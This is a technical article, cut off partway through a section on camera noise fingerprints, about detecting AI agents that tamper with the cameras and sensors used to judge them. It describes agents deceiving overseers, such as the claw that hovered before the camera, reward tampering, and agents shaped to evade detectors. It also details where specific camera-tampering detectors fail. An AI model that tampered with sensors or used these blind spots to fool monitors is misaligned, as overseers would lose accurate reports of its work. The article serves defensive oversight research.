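# Detecting AI agents that tamper with the sensors used to judge them

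## What it means for an agent to tamper with a sensor

Sensor tampering is a way for an AI agent to earn a good evaluation without doing its task. Overseers often cannot check an outcome directly, so they rely on cameras, test results and other instruments. An agent that interferes with those instruments can produce a record of success when it has failed. Evaluations of robots are especially vulnerable, because overseers usually have to infer from imperfect sensor readings whether a physical task succeeded. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behavior and finds that the easier a score is to produce and the more frequent it is, the less it tends to reveal about the task.

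A much-cited early case is a simulated robot claw that OpenAI trained to grasp an object in 2017 with DeepMind's safety team. People watched the claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding the object, rather than scoring it with a written formula. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) reports that the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it looked to the judges as if it was grasping the object although it held nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the judges having only one camera angle, and adds that the agent never acquired the fine motor skills that a grasp requires.

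Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the training method. The agent acts, and the system sends a person two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long. The person says which clip is better; in the paper's experiments an average answer took three to five seconds. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to give every moment a number r such that the totals predict those answers:

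P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r over each clip. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a numerical reward, adjusts the agent to collect as much r as it can.

Only the person watching can judge whether the claw has closed on the object, and from one viewpoint a claw in front of an object looks much like a claw around it. The person could therefore prefer clips that merely showed the claw in the right part of the picture. The reward model learned to score that pose highly, so the agent could earn a high reward without learning the harder skill of grasping. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth.

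The problem with the claw extends beyond one badly placed camera. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a judge who sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and gives each run a score, G_obs, equal to its expected true value, G, under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, and observations that follow deterministically from events, ordinary training favors the agent with the highest average G_obs. They prove that if this agent is not the one with the highest average G, it must either increase the amount by which the judge overestimates it, max(0, G_obs − G), or sacrifice some true value to make a good impression, or both.

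### Measurements and outcomes

A *measurement* is what a sensor or check reports about an outcome. The *ground truth* is what happened, whether or not any sensor shows it. In the claw experiment, the measurement was the judge's verdict on a clip, and the ground truth was whether the claw held the object.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) call a case where all the measurements look good a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if the outcome is bad, as with the hovering claw. They avoid "true positive" and "false positive" because those terms describe whether a detector's prediction was right, and a detector can be right about a fake positive.

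*Sensor tampering* means acting on a sensor, its data or what it measures so that the record shows a good outcome that did not happen. Successful tampering produces fake positives, but so do several other causes, and an overseer who confuses them will choose the wrong remedy.

A broken or weak sensor can produce fake positives without any tampering. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot passing a cube and inserting a peg. A scripted controller moved the arms, and small random changes in the object's position and friction made some attempts fail. The robot's own success check, which used only readings from its joints, passed 500 attempts at each task, but 47.6% of those cube transfers and 31.8% of those insertions had failed. No training had rewarded the controller for satisfying the check, so these fake positives did not come from tampering,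 and the fix is a better check.

Sensor tampering, in which an agent causes false readings that mislead whoever judges it, differs from an outside attack that misleads the agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for robots that run on large AI models, covers outside attackers who alter what a robot's cameras pick up, for instance by placing objects with text on them where the robot will read the text as an instruction.

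An agent may also rewrite the rule that turns sensor readings into reward, without touching the sensors. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from tampering with the rule's input. Their hypothetical example of rewriting the rule is an agent that receives wireless updates and designs its own update, which makes its reward function always give the maximum reward. Their example of corrupting the input is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. Of these two agents, only the car tampers with a sensor. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, make the same distinction and expect sensor tampering mainly from systems with bodies and reward tampering mainly from systems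 such as coding assistants. However, the literature reviewed in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that software agents also falsify measurements.

Sensor tampering is most often confused with exploiting a poor metric. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, an agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race, but it did not tamper with the score counter, which worked as designed.

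The same principle applies when the sensor is a camera. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that scores video against a written instruction. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, and failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. The video accurately showed which drawer had opened, but the reward model scored it incorrectly, so a forensic examination of the footage would find no tampering.

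### Hard cases

Exploiting a metric is the wider category, and Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward's input as one variety of it. To mark off that variety they write a sensor's reading as

O = O(S; Θ)

where S is the part of the world that matters to the task and Θ is everything else that shapes the reading, such as where the camera points. Some variation in Θ is harmless. If the agent carries the camera on its head, Θ changes whenever the head turns. Tampering begins when the agent pushes Θ outside the range that the designers intended.

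The restriction to task-relevant features is why holding a picture up to the camera counts as tampering. In one sense the camera still works, since it shows whatever is in front of it, but its reading no longer depends on what the designers wanted to watch. The claw counts for the same reason. The designers assumed that a claw over an object on the screen meant a claw on the object in the scene, and the learned pose made that assumption false.

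Under a strict definition, the claw arguably did not deceive anyone, because it had no idea of a camera, let alone of a person to fool. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. This literature defines intent purely by behavior. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) tests for it by asking whether the agent would have chosen differently had the outcome been certain anyway. For the claw, the answer depends on whether the test is applied to the finished agent or to the training process. The finished agent maps readings to movements and may be unable to choose anything else. Training would have gone differently, because if every clip had won approval, nothing would have pushed the claw into the camera's line of sight. It is even less clear whether the claw in any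 sense believed that it was empty-handed.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception more broadly, as the systematic production of false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The claw meets this definition, which doesn't require a system to literally have beliefs or goals.

For detection, the lower bar is the right one, because an overseer holding false footage needs to know that it is false, whatever went on inside the agent. The definition should still require that the agent behaves this way because the behavior makes the record look good. A robot that accidentally knocks a camera askew once has not tampered with it, but a robot that keeps doing so because training rewarded the resulting view has, even if it has no concept of cameras. As Everitt and colleagues put it, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, "competence often precedes comprehension".

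A robot that cleans only the part of a room that the camera covers has not tampered with anything. The picture accurately shows a clean floor, and the mistake is to assume that it represents the whole room. If the robot instead shoves clutter out of view, it has tampered, because it has acted on the scene to break the connection between the clutter and the picture. Lang and colleagues describe a software counterpart, a hypothetical assistant that installs programs for a user and learns to hide the error messages when an installation fails.

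Footage of the robot that shoves things aside should show objects leaving the frame. Footage of the other robot contains no trace of the dirty half of the room, so finding it takes a second camera or a visit. The distinction between the two cases is imprecise, because designers seldom write down what they expect a camera to show, and the "intended range" is only as precise as that expectation.

### The diamond in the vault

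Much of the research on this problem uses a single thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published through the Alignment Research Center. A camera films a diamond in a vault, and an AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect the diamond from thieves.

The system has two main parts, a predictor and a search procedure. Given the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, the predictor generates the video the camera would record next. The search procedure tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video scores highest according to a model of human ratings. People can follow some of the action sequences step by step, but many others are far too complicated, so people can judge them only by the predicted video. This is dangerous because a plan that protects the diamond may end with the same picture as one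 that swaps it for a fake or interferes with the camera.

Christiano and colleagues favor having many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but decline to rely on them. This is partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor, and partly because they consider an endless contest between overseers and their own system dangerous in itself. Other researchers, including Roger and colleagues, have since built test datasets based on the vault example.

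Between the diamond and the person who judges the video lies an *imaging chain*. Each link gives tampering a different point of entry.

| Link | What normally happens | Tampering that enters here |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The diamond rests on its pedestal | A staged scene, such as a replica on the pedestal |
| Light | Light travels from the pedestal to the camera | An object that blocks the view or stands in for it, as the claw did |
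| Lens | The camera points at the pedestal, in focus | A covered, blurred or moved camera |
| Sensor chip | The chip turns light into numbers, with some noise of its own | Interference that degrades or blinds the chip |
| Encoding | Software compresses the numbers into video frames | Spliced or generated frames |
| Transmission | The frames travel to the overseers | Replay, meaning old genuine footage in place of the live picture |
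| Storage | A server keeps the recording | Edits to the recording, or a substitute for it |
| Judge | A person or a model reads the video | None; an error here is a misjudgment of honest footage |

How an overseer can detect tampering depends on whether it happens before or after the sensor chip. If an agent tampers before the chip, for example by replacing the diamond with a replica, a real camera still records real light at the stated time. Checks on the file alone will therefore pass the replica, and the overseer needs clues in the physical scene or a different kind of sensor. If the agent tampers after the chip, the vault looks unchanged, and the traces are in the data, as breaks in noise, compression or timing. An agent can use some tricks at more than one point. It might send old footage down the cable or play it on a screen in front of the lens, and a check designed for one route can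 miss the other.

Whether the agent itself uses the camera also matters. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent which steers by the same images that determine its reward has some reason to keep them accurate, since false images would mislead it too. That reason disappears when the overseers use a separate camera, as they probably would for a vault.

### Three grades of learned tamperer

Forensic methods were developed to catch human forgers, who know what they are faking and for whom. A *learned tamperer* is an agent whose tampering arose from training or its own planning, without a human scripting it. How the tampering arose affects which traces the agent is likely to leave.

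The *accidental tamperer* finds a rewarded trick by chance. The claw is an example. It found a pose that the judges liked through trial and error, and training reinforced it. That process favors hiding the trick only from the judge whose approval counts, so the trick may be obvious from any other angle.

The *planning tamperer* works out in advance that misleading the sensors will score well. The vault's search procedure is the standard example. It can choose a complicated deception that it has never tried, because the predictor forecasts how the deception will look on camera. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a forum post about the vault, describes such plans as decoupling what people observe from the parts of the world they care about. It also identifies a useful weakness, which is that a planner gains nothing by fooling cameras that don't affect its score, whereas a thief wants to fool everyone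 who might look. A planner may still fool those extra cameras if the easiest trick happens to work on all of them.

The *detector-trained tamperer* learned its behavior while a detector was in use, and the detector's verdicts influenced which behavior survived. The agent doesn't need a plan to evade the detector, because penalizing the tampering that overseers catch can leave behind the tampering they miss. The same can happen when people only discard a flagged agent and build another. Commenters on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* raise this worry, and its author accepts it. An agent can be both a planner and detector-trained, which makes it the hardest kind to catch.

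### How to score a detector

*Recall* is the share of tampered cases that a detector flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of untampered cases that it flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything has perfect recall. In Bedi's peg-insertion task, which tested for ordinary failure rather than tampering, a detector that read only the robot's joints caught 65% of the failed insertions and wrongly flagged 19% of the successful ones. A detector that used a camera image caught 94% and wrongly flagged 1%.

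Most detectors output a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. *AUROC* summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a random tampered case a higher score than a random untampered one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A good AUROC can hide a bad weakness. The reward model that Luo and colleagues tested on drawers separated successes from failures with an AUROC of .850. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was .539, barely better than guessing. The overall number is a weighted average,

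AUROC = λ × (AUROC on wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC on other failures)

where λ is the wrong-drawer share of all failures. At the start of training that share was about 17%, which implies roughly .91 on the other failures. Those were easy and numerous, and they carried the average. Roger and colleagues avoid this trap by computing AUROC only between real positives and fake positives, so that a detector earns no credit for spotting failures that the measurements already reveal.

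The false alarm rate is easier to estimate than recall. Overseers can run the detector on a *trusted set*, a collection of cases simple enough that they are sure no tampering took place, and count the alarms, though harder cases may well cause more false alarms. Estimating recall requires cases known to involve tampering. Roger and colleagues built theirs by hand and did not train an AI to tamper. Recall measured on hand-made examples covers only tampering that people thought of, and an AI that learns to tamper may use other methods.

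When tampering is rare, even a detector with high recall and a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot guards a vault for 10,000 episodes and tampers with a sensor in 1% of them. A detector with 90% recall and a 2.5% false alarm rate would flag about 90 of the 100 episodes with tampering and about 248 of the 9,900 without it.

- Of the 100 tampered episodes, it flags 90.
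- Of the 9,900 untampered episodes, it flags about 248.
- Of roughly 338 alarms in all, 90 are real, or about 27%.

In general, if p is the share of episodes with tampering, the share of alarms that are real is

(p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 29%, while a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise it to 90%. The detector is still useful, because an episode without an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being tampered with, and a human investigator can review 338 alarms much faster than 10,000 episodes. It is less suited to automatic penalties. If every alarm reduced the robot's reward, nearly three-quarters of the penalties would fall on episodes in which it had guarded the diamond without tampering.

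## Covered, blurred and moved cameras

The simplest way to tamper with a camera is to spoil its view. Security engineers have worked on detecting this automatically for about two decades, since a guard watching dozens of screens can easily miss one that has gone dark. Mantini and Shah (2023), in *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection*, describe the three standard classes:

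- A *covered* camera has something blocking all or part of its view.
- A *defocused* camera has a lens that is out of focus, which blurs the picture.
- A *moved* camera points in a different direction than before.

A camera can be covered, blurred or moved without any agent's involvement. Dust can settle on the lens, the autofocus can fail at nightfall, or wind can turn the camera. A detector reacts to the changed picture whatever the cause, so after an alarm the overseers still have to find out whether the agent was responsible.

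Spoiling a camera's view helps an agent only if overseers judge it more favorably without that evidence. In Bedi's simulations, the robot's own success check passed many attempts that a camera image showed had failed. If an agent blocked that camera and the overseers relied on the robot's check instead, they would record those failures as successes.

### Comparing the view with a reference

Almost every detector compares the current picture with a *reference*, which records what the camera normally shows. Mantini and Shah write the comparison as

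R = D(T(I), F(I_ref))

Here I is the current frame and I_ref is one or more normal frames. T extracts a feature of the current frame, such as its average brightness. F predicts what that feature should be, and D measures the difference. The detector raises an alarm when R passes a threshold. The choice of feature largely determines which tampering the detector can catch and which harmless events trigger false alarms.

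| Cue | How tampering changes it | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | A cover usually darkens or lightens the picture | Lamps, clouds and automatic exposure |
| Histogram (the number of pixels at each brightness level) | A cover crowds the pixels into a few levels | Large objects entering the scene |
| Edges and local gradient (differences between neighboring pixels) | A plain cover removes edges, and blur weakens them | Objects with many edges leaving the scene |
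| Frequency content | Blur removes high frequencies, which carry fine detail | Moving objects, or a lamp going off |
| Keypoints (distinctive corners that software can find again in another frame) | Moving the camera shifts them all together | Matching errors |
| Learned reference | The picture differs from the one a neural network expects | A camera or scene outside the network's training |

Some detectors reduce the histogram to a single number, its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels at each level. A picture of one color has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. *Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms* (Hagui, Mahjoub and Boukhris, 2016) found that an entropy-based detector mistook large objects passing close to the lens for covers.

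Mantini and Shah compared the cues by adding artificial tampering to about a quarter of the frames in a day of outdoor video and testing ten features one at a time. The best feature for detecting covers, a difference in entropy, had an AUROC of only 0.67. At its best threshold, it caught 37% of the covered frames and wrongly flagged 8% of the normal ones. The best feature for detecting blur, gradient strength, had an AUROC of 0.62. Detectors therefore tend to combine several cues.

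An early example is the 2006 system that Ribnick, Atev and colleagues, in *Real-Time Detection of Camera Tampering*, built for places such as train stations. It kept one pool of frames from the last ten seconds and another from the two minutes before that. For each of three histogram measures, it computed

D_norm = log(D_between / D_long)

where D_between is the median difference between recent and older frames, and D_long is the median difference among the older frames. Dividing by D_long makes the detector more tolerant in busy scenes. Because it uses medians, a change has to last about five seconds to have much effect, so a passing train does not set it off. In 19 hours of video with 20 tampering events, it missed one event and raised five false alarms, four of them when someone switched off a light. Lowering all the thresholds by a quarter caught every event but produced 23 false alarms.

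Three years later, *Adaptive Camera Tamper Detection for Video Surveillance* (Sağlam, 2009) used a separate test for each class. The blur test compared the high-frequency content of the current frame with that of a slowly updated background. It first raised 27 false alarms, mostly because the frame lost edges when moving objects left it. Ignoring regions with movement cut the false alarms to two without adding misses. Overall, Sağlam's tests missed 6 of 40 blurs, 2 of 20 moves and 2 of 42 covers. The 2006 method, for which Sağlam had to guess some settings, missed 14, 6 and 3 on the same videos. A short version, *Real Time Adaptive Camera Tamper Detection for Video Surveillance* (2009), stresses that operators start to ignore a system that raises too many unnecessary alarms.

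These early studies each used their own videos, which made their results hard to compare. In 2019 Mantini and Shah released a shared dataset, the University of Houston's *UHCTD*. It contains real footage from two outdoor cameras, with covering, blurring and movement added by software. The footage totals 288 hours over six days, according to *rSVDdpd* (2021), a paper on estimating backgrounds. Mantini and Shah's *Camera Tampering Detection using Generative Reference Model and Deep Learned Features*, also from 2019, replaced the stored reference with a neural network that generates pictures of the normal view.

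### A detector from 2026

Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) returned to simple cues in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*. Their detector looks for a cover that wipes out the picture's texture and for a sudden, large change in the scene's brightness. It needs no training, and engineers can trace every alarm to a few numbers.

For each frame, the detector computes two averages. The mean, μ, is the average brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, sampled from every fourth column. The gradient, g, is the average difference between a pixel and its immediate neighbors to the right and below, sampled at every fourth pixel in both directions. The reference values μ* and g* are the averages of μ and g over the last 12 frames that raised no alarm. Because frames that raise an alarm are excluded, a cover that stays in place cannot gradually shift the reference values.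 When Ma and colleagues tested long-lasting covers, the detector kept its alarm on, while a version that updated its reference with every frame soon stopped raising the alarm.

In the main experiment, the detector reported a cover when three conditions held together:

- The gradient fell below 45% of its reference, g < 0.45 g*.
- The mean shifted by more than 20 levels but no more than 45, 20 < |μ − μ*| ≤ 45.
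- The mean itself lay between 60 and 120.

Suppose the reference has a mean of 110 and a gradient of 12, so that the gradient has to fall below 5.4.

| | Covered | Blurred | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 109 | 108 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Gradient below 5.4? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shift in the mean | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Alarm? | Yes | No | No |

The blurred frame has lost as much texture as the covered one, but it doesn't raise an alarm because blur spreads light without changing the total much. The moved camera shows a different part of a similar scene, so neither number changes enough to raise one.

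A second rule covers sudden changes of scene. It applies when the mean brightness jumps by more than 80 levels from one frame to the next and the gradient drops by at least a fifth of its reference value. If the texture has only just collapsed, the cover rule is used instead. Another check compares the mean brightness with the reference to catch large changes that take more than one frame.

Three gates then suppress alarms that lighting probably caused. The first divides the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 cells. It cancels the cover alarm if the brightness has changed almost everywhere but neighboring cells still differ, because the scene is then probably still visible under new lighting. The second suppresses scene-change alarms when the camera switches between day and night modes. It relies on a signal from the camera, which overseers should protect from the agent. The third suppresses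 scene-change alarms for a set time after a very rapid change in brightness. In a separate stress test with 60 such changes, it cut false alarms from 46 to 13.

The rapid-brightness gate can also disable the scene-change rule it is meant to refine. If the gate's threshold is no higher than the rule's 80 levels, every jump large enough to trigger the rule also triggers the suppression. Ma and colleagues prove this and require the gate's threshold to be higher. They left the gate off in their main experiment.

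### How well it works

The main experiment used 400 short clips, 80 of each type, with any changes made artificially. Ma and colleagues scored the detector on 160 clips with covers or replaced scenes, which should raise an alarm, and 160 that were unaltered or had lighting changes, which should not. Its F1 was 0.800. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They tested the 80 moved views separately because they do not claim that the detector catches them.

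| Method | F1 | False alarm rate | Alarms on 80 covers | Alarms on 80 moved views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.800 | 6.9% | 75 | 3 |
| Gradient rule alone | 0.756 | 5.0% | 77 | 4 |
| Histogram difference | 0.777 | 57.5% | 80 | 17 |
| Frame difference | 0.750 | 65.6% | 79 | 77 |

The frame-difference method subtracts the reference picture from the current one, pixel by pixel. It flagged 77 of the 80 moved views, but also every lighting change and almost a third of the unaltered clips, so it would be a poor way to detect movement. Matching keypoints is more direct. In a small trial by Ma and colleagues, it caught all six moved views but also flagged three of six unaltered clips.

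These figures somewhat overstate the full detector's performance, because the artificial covers shifted the mean by 24 to 40 levels, well inside the range the detector accepts. When Ma and colleagues varied the shift from 5 to 80 levels, detection peaked inside that range and fell beyond it.

UHCTD was a much harder test. Only 22 of its 576 tampering events met the detector's conditions, and the detector caught 9 of those. It caught 6 of the 9 covers that met the conditions (recall 0.667, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.93). It caught 6 of the 382 events that were clearly outside its scope (recall 0.016), and 9 of the remaining 172, which lost texture without the required shift in brightness. On one of the two cameras, it flagged 2.8% of the tampered frames and 4.9% of the normal ones, so a flagged frame there was slightly less likely to have been tampered with than an unflagged one.

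Of the 192 covers in UHCTD, 183 fell outside the detector's scope because they left too much texture in the picture. This may be partly an artifact of the data. Mantini and Shah used a similar method for their survey, simulating covers by pasting random texture over part of the image. A hand or cloth pressed against a real lens is too close to be in focus and usually looks smooth.

Results on real covers support this explanation. Ma and colleagues tested their cover rule on photographs from two outdoor cameras whose lenses people had obstructed. It flagged only 20% to 39% of the obstructed pictures. The gradient condition alone flagged all of them, so the brightness limits caused the misses. But it also flagged at least 15% of the normal pictures, and all of them when the reference came from one camera and the test pictures from the other.

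This trade-off would probably be more favorable in a robot laboratory. Outdoor detectors need strict limits on brightness because daylight keeps changing. Overseers who keep the lighting steady could drop those limits and rely mainly on a loss of texture in the image, which should catch an agent that crudely covers the lens. They would still have to measure the false alarm rate on their own cameras.

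Measuring a low false alarm rate takes a long time. Ma and colleagues ran the detector on 9.09 hours of footage without tampering and got no false alarms. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is exp(−9.09λ). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

λ = −ln(0.05) / 9.09 ≈ 0.33 per hour, or about 7.9 per day

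Nine hours without a false alarm is therefore still consistent with a rate of up to roughly eight a day for each camera. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about 72 hours without a false alarm. Most of the footage also came from clips about a minute and a half long, which are too short to show much of a gradual change such as nightfall.

### Other recent detectors

The photographs of obstructed lenses came from Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (2026), in *Poster*. They wanted to protect outdoor wildlife cameras. These cameras take occasional still pictures, so a detector cannot compare one video frame with the next. Attarha and colleagues instead stored eight normal pictures, chosen to represent different times of day and weather.

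The method matches keypoints between a new picture and stored ones. If there are too few matches, it checks sharpness to detect blur, then the spread of brightness to detect a blocked lens. If there are enough, it uses their positions to estimate how far the camera has rotated, and raises an alarm above 50 degrees. The method was right on 90.5% of 1,200 test pictures, half of them abnormal. A neural network trained on 2,400 pictures was right on 99.75%, but it would need new training pictures, including abnormal ones, if the camera were moved to a new position.

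Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in a network adapted to one UHCTD camera. On later days from the same camera, the network detected 89% of tampered frames with a false alarm rate of 4.9%. On the other camera, the network detected no tampering at any threshold that kept false alarms below 5%. A robot laboratory with fixed cameras could accept this limitation and train a network for each camera, but it would need examples of tampering to do so.

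Some detectors judge a single picture without a stored reference. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) trains a network for car cameras to estimate the severity, s, of twelve problems, including blur, fog and a blocked lens. The camera's health score is the product of the terms (1 − s)^w, where w is larger for more dangerous problems. At a severity of 0.3, a blocked lens alone lowers the score to 0.52, which counts as critical, while image compression alone lowers it only to 0.76. Multiplying the terms keeps one serious fault from being hidden, as it could be in an average. In tests with artificial faults, the score usually dropped before a standard object detector began to fail. The monitor would probably miss a moved camera, since a camera pointed at the wrong wall can still take a clear picture.

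General video models might eventually do some of this work. *VIABench* (2026), a benchmark built from videos that blind people recorded, includes a task where a model must announce when a finger or strap covers part of the lens and name the blocked region.

### Slow changes

A reference has to adapt to harmless changes, such as the movement of the sun, or it will cause constant false alarms. But this means it can also adapt to tampering. For example, Sağlam's test for moved cameras compares the current background with an older copy. After someone turns the camera, the current background updates first, and its difference from the older copy raises an alarm. Once the older copy updates too, both show the new view and the difference disappears.

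Excluding suspicious frames, as Ma and colleagues do, solves this problem only for changes that raise an alarm at the start. Mantini and Shah point out that selective updating depends on the detector's ability to recognize tampering in the first place. If a change is gradual enough, the detector accepts every frame as normal and adds it to the reference. Suppose a feature drifts by d in each frame. The average of the previous N frames then lags behind the current frame by

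d × (N + 1) / 2

This gap stays the same however long the drift continues. With a fixed reference, the gap after n frames is d × n, so it grows until it passes the threshold.

Attarha and colleagues' eight stored pictures are a fixed reference of this kind, so they go out of date when the seasons change or someone rearranges the scene. *rSVDdpd* offers a compromise, a background that still updates but gives less weight to unusual data. On UHCTD footage with an artificial cover, the standard method left traces of the cover in the background even for frames without tampering, and the robust method in *rSVDdpd* largely removed them.

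Other cameras can also serve as the reference. The system in *High-Quality Virtual Single-Viewpoint Surgical Video* (2025) combines five overlapping views of an operation. It matches keypoints between every pair of views and treats a growing misalignment as a sign that a camera has moved. The misalignment from a slow turn of one camera would still accumulate, because the other four stay in place. The raw measurements were too noisy to use without further processing.

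Unlike street surveillance, a robot evaluation has a beginning and an end, so overseers can photograph the scene before each run, while the robot is switched off, and compare that picture with one taken under the same lighting after the run. They can also keep an approved picture from the day they installed the camera to reveal changes that build up over many runs. Replacing that picture should require a person's approval.

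### When the robot blocks its own camera

A robot's arm, or the object it is carrying, often passes between the camera and the work. Security systems treat this as ordinary foreground. Ribnick and colleagues' detector ignores brief obstructions, and Sağlam's blur test leaves out regions that contain movement. This makes sense in a train station, but in a robot evaluation an arm that blocks the view for two seconds may hide the only part of the task that matters. The rest of the picture stays sharp and the camera still points the right way, so none of the tests above would reliably raise an alarm.

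Overseers need a separate check that the decisive spot was visible at the decisive moment. For a robot inserting a peg, that might mean the rim of the hole was visible when the gripper let go. The claw that hovered in front of its object would have failed this check, because the place where it was supposed to touch the object was not visible on camera.

Robotics researchers have developed several measures of visibility, mostly to help robots choose good camera angles, and overseers could adapt them. *Recovering the View* (2026), a benchmark in which robots have to see past obstructions, uses a ratio:

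v = visible pixels of the target / pixels of the target that would be visible without the obstruction

If the rim of the hole would normally fill 400 pixels and only 60 are visible, v is 0.15. The ratio alone is not enough, since a distant hole could be fully visible and still too small to judge. *VISTA* (2026), a system for choosing camera views of long tasks, therefore also uses the target's apparent size, and it measures the part being acted on instead of the whole object. *Imagine-TAMP* (2026), a robot planner, uses the number of visible pixels, n, directly. Its penalty for a poor view is exp(−n/σ), where σ sets how quickly the penalty falls as n increases.

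A visibility score should use the lowest value during the decisive period, because an average over the whole run can hide a short gap. If the target is fully visible for 28 seconds of a 30-second run and completely hidden for the other two, the average is 0.93 but the minimum is 0.

Calculating v requires knowing where the target is even when the camera cannot see it. *EgoAVFlow* (2026), a method for steering a robot's camera, uses a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. It draws a line from the camera to each point of interest and counts the point as visible if it lies within the camera's field of view and nothing, including the robot's own body, blocks the line. It calculates the body's position from the robot's planned movements, but overseers should measure that position independently, since an agent may not follow its plan.

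Where no such model exists, an AI model can grade the view. In *InfoField3D* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o rates how well a picture shows the parts that matter for a task. A score of 0 means the target is invisible or unrecognizable, 5 means about half of the key region is visible, and 10 means everything relevant is clear. The paper treats these ratings as fairly subjective. Aher's method is more mechanical because its network also marks which parts of a picture are unreliable. Averaging those marks inside a box around the target would expose a smudge that covers 2% of the picture but most of the hole.

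### Scoring a run that nobody could see

A run that fails the visibility requirement hasn't been shown to succeed or fail, and the reward for such runs affects what an agent learns. If an unseen result earns more than a visible failure, an agent that expects to fail does better by blocking the camera. Rewarding unseen results no more than visible failures removes that incentive.

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a reward model that grades robots from one front camera and two wrist cameras, has a similar rule. Its grading instructions give no credit for progress when the evidence is inconclusive, and a failure visible in any one view overrides the others. Under a strict rule, some competent runs get no credit because the arm happened to block the view. An agent can learn to avoid this by keeping the view clear, if the task allows it.

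For many tasks, the robot can move its arm out of the way at the end. A peg in a hole will still be there a second later, so a clear final picture shows whether the task succeeded even if the arm hid the insertion. This doesn't work when the task is to guard something. If an arm hides the diamond in the vault for two seconds, a clear picture afterward can't show whether the diamond was swapped, so the view has to stay clear throughout the run.

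When a task makes some blocking unavoidable, overseers can learn how much is normal by measuring v at the decisive moment in trusted runs. They can then investigate an agent whose values are much lower. Comparing the decisive moment with the rest of the same run would be misleading, because an honest agent's arm also blocks the view most when it is touching the work.

For cameras that the agent can steer, *Recovering the View* calculates how much more of the target the robot saw by moving the camera than it would have seen by keeping it still. The benchmark uses this figure to reward good camera work, but frequent negative values at decisive moments would suggest that the agent is turning the camera away. None of these scores can show that the visible object is genuine, so a convincing decoy in plain view would pass.

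## Spliced and generated footage

An agent with access to the recording can change the footage without touching the camera, so any traces of tampering will be in the data rather than in the room.

- *Splicing within a frame* replaces some of the pixels. An agent could paste a diamond onto an empty pedestal, or cover a thief with a patch of background.
- *Splicing between frames* changes the sequence but leaves each picture intact. An agent could delete the two seconds in which a robot dropped an object, insert frames from another recording, or duplicate frames from a quiet moment.
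- *Generated footage* comes entirely from a video model, so it has no join between true and false material.

*FOCAL* (Verde, Bestagini and colleagues, 2020) formally defines both kinds of splicing, using two videos, X and Y, with frames of the same size. A splice within a frame shows the pixels of Y inside some region R and the pixels of X everywhere else. A splice between frames joins the sequences as [X₁, …, X_N, Y₁, …, Y_M], and frame N + 1 is the splicing point. A good detector locates R or the splicing point, so overseers know what the edit may have hidden.

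Spliced and generated footage overlap in practice, because current tools can relight a real video, replace a person in it, or continue it past its last frame. A continuation of real vault footage would start with the right room, lighting and camera angle.

### The camera's noise pattern

Small manufacturing flaws make some pixels on a sensor chip more sensitive to light than others. The resulting pattern stays the same over time and differs from chip to chip, so it works as a fingerprint. Forensic researchers call it photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, give the standard model, which for a single pixel is

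I = I₀(1 + K) + noise

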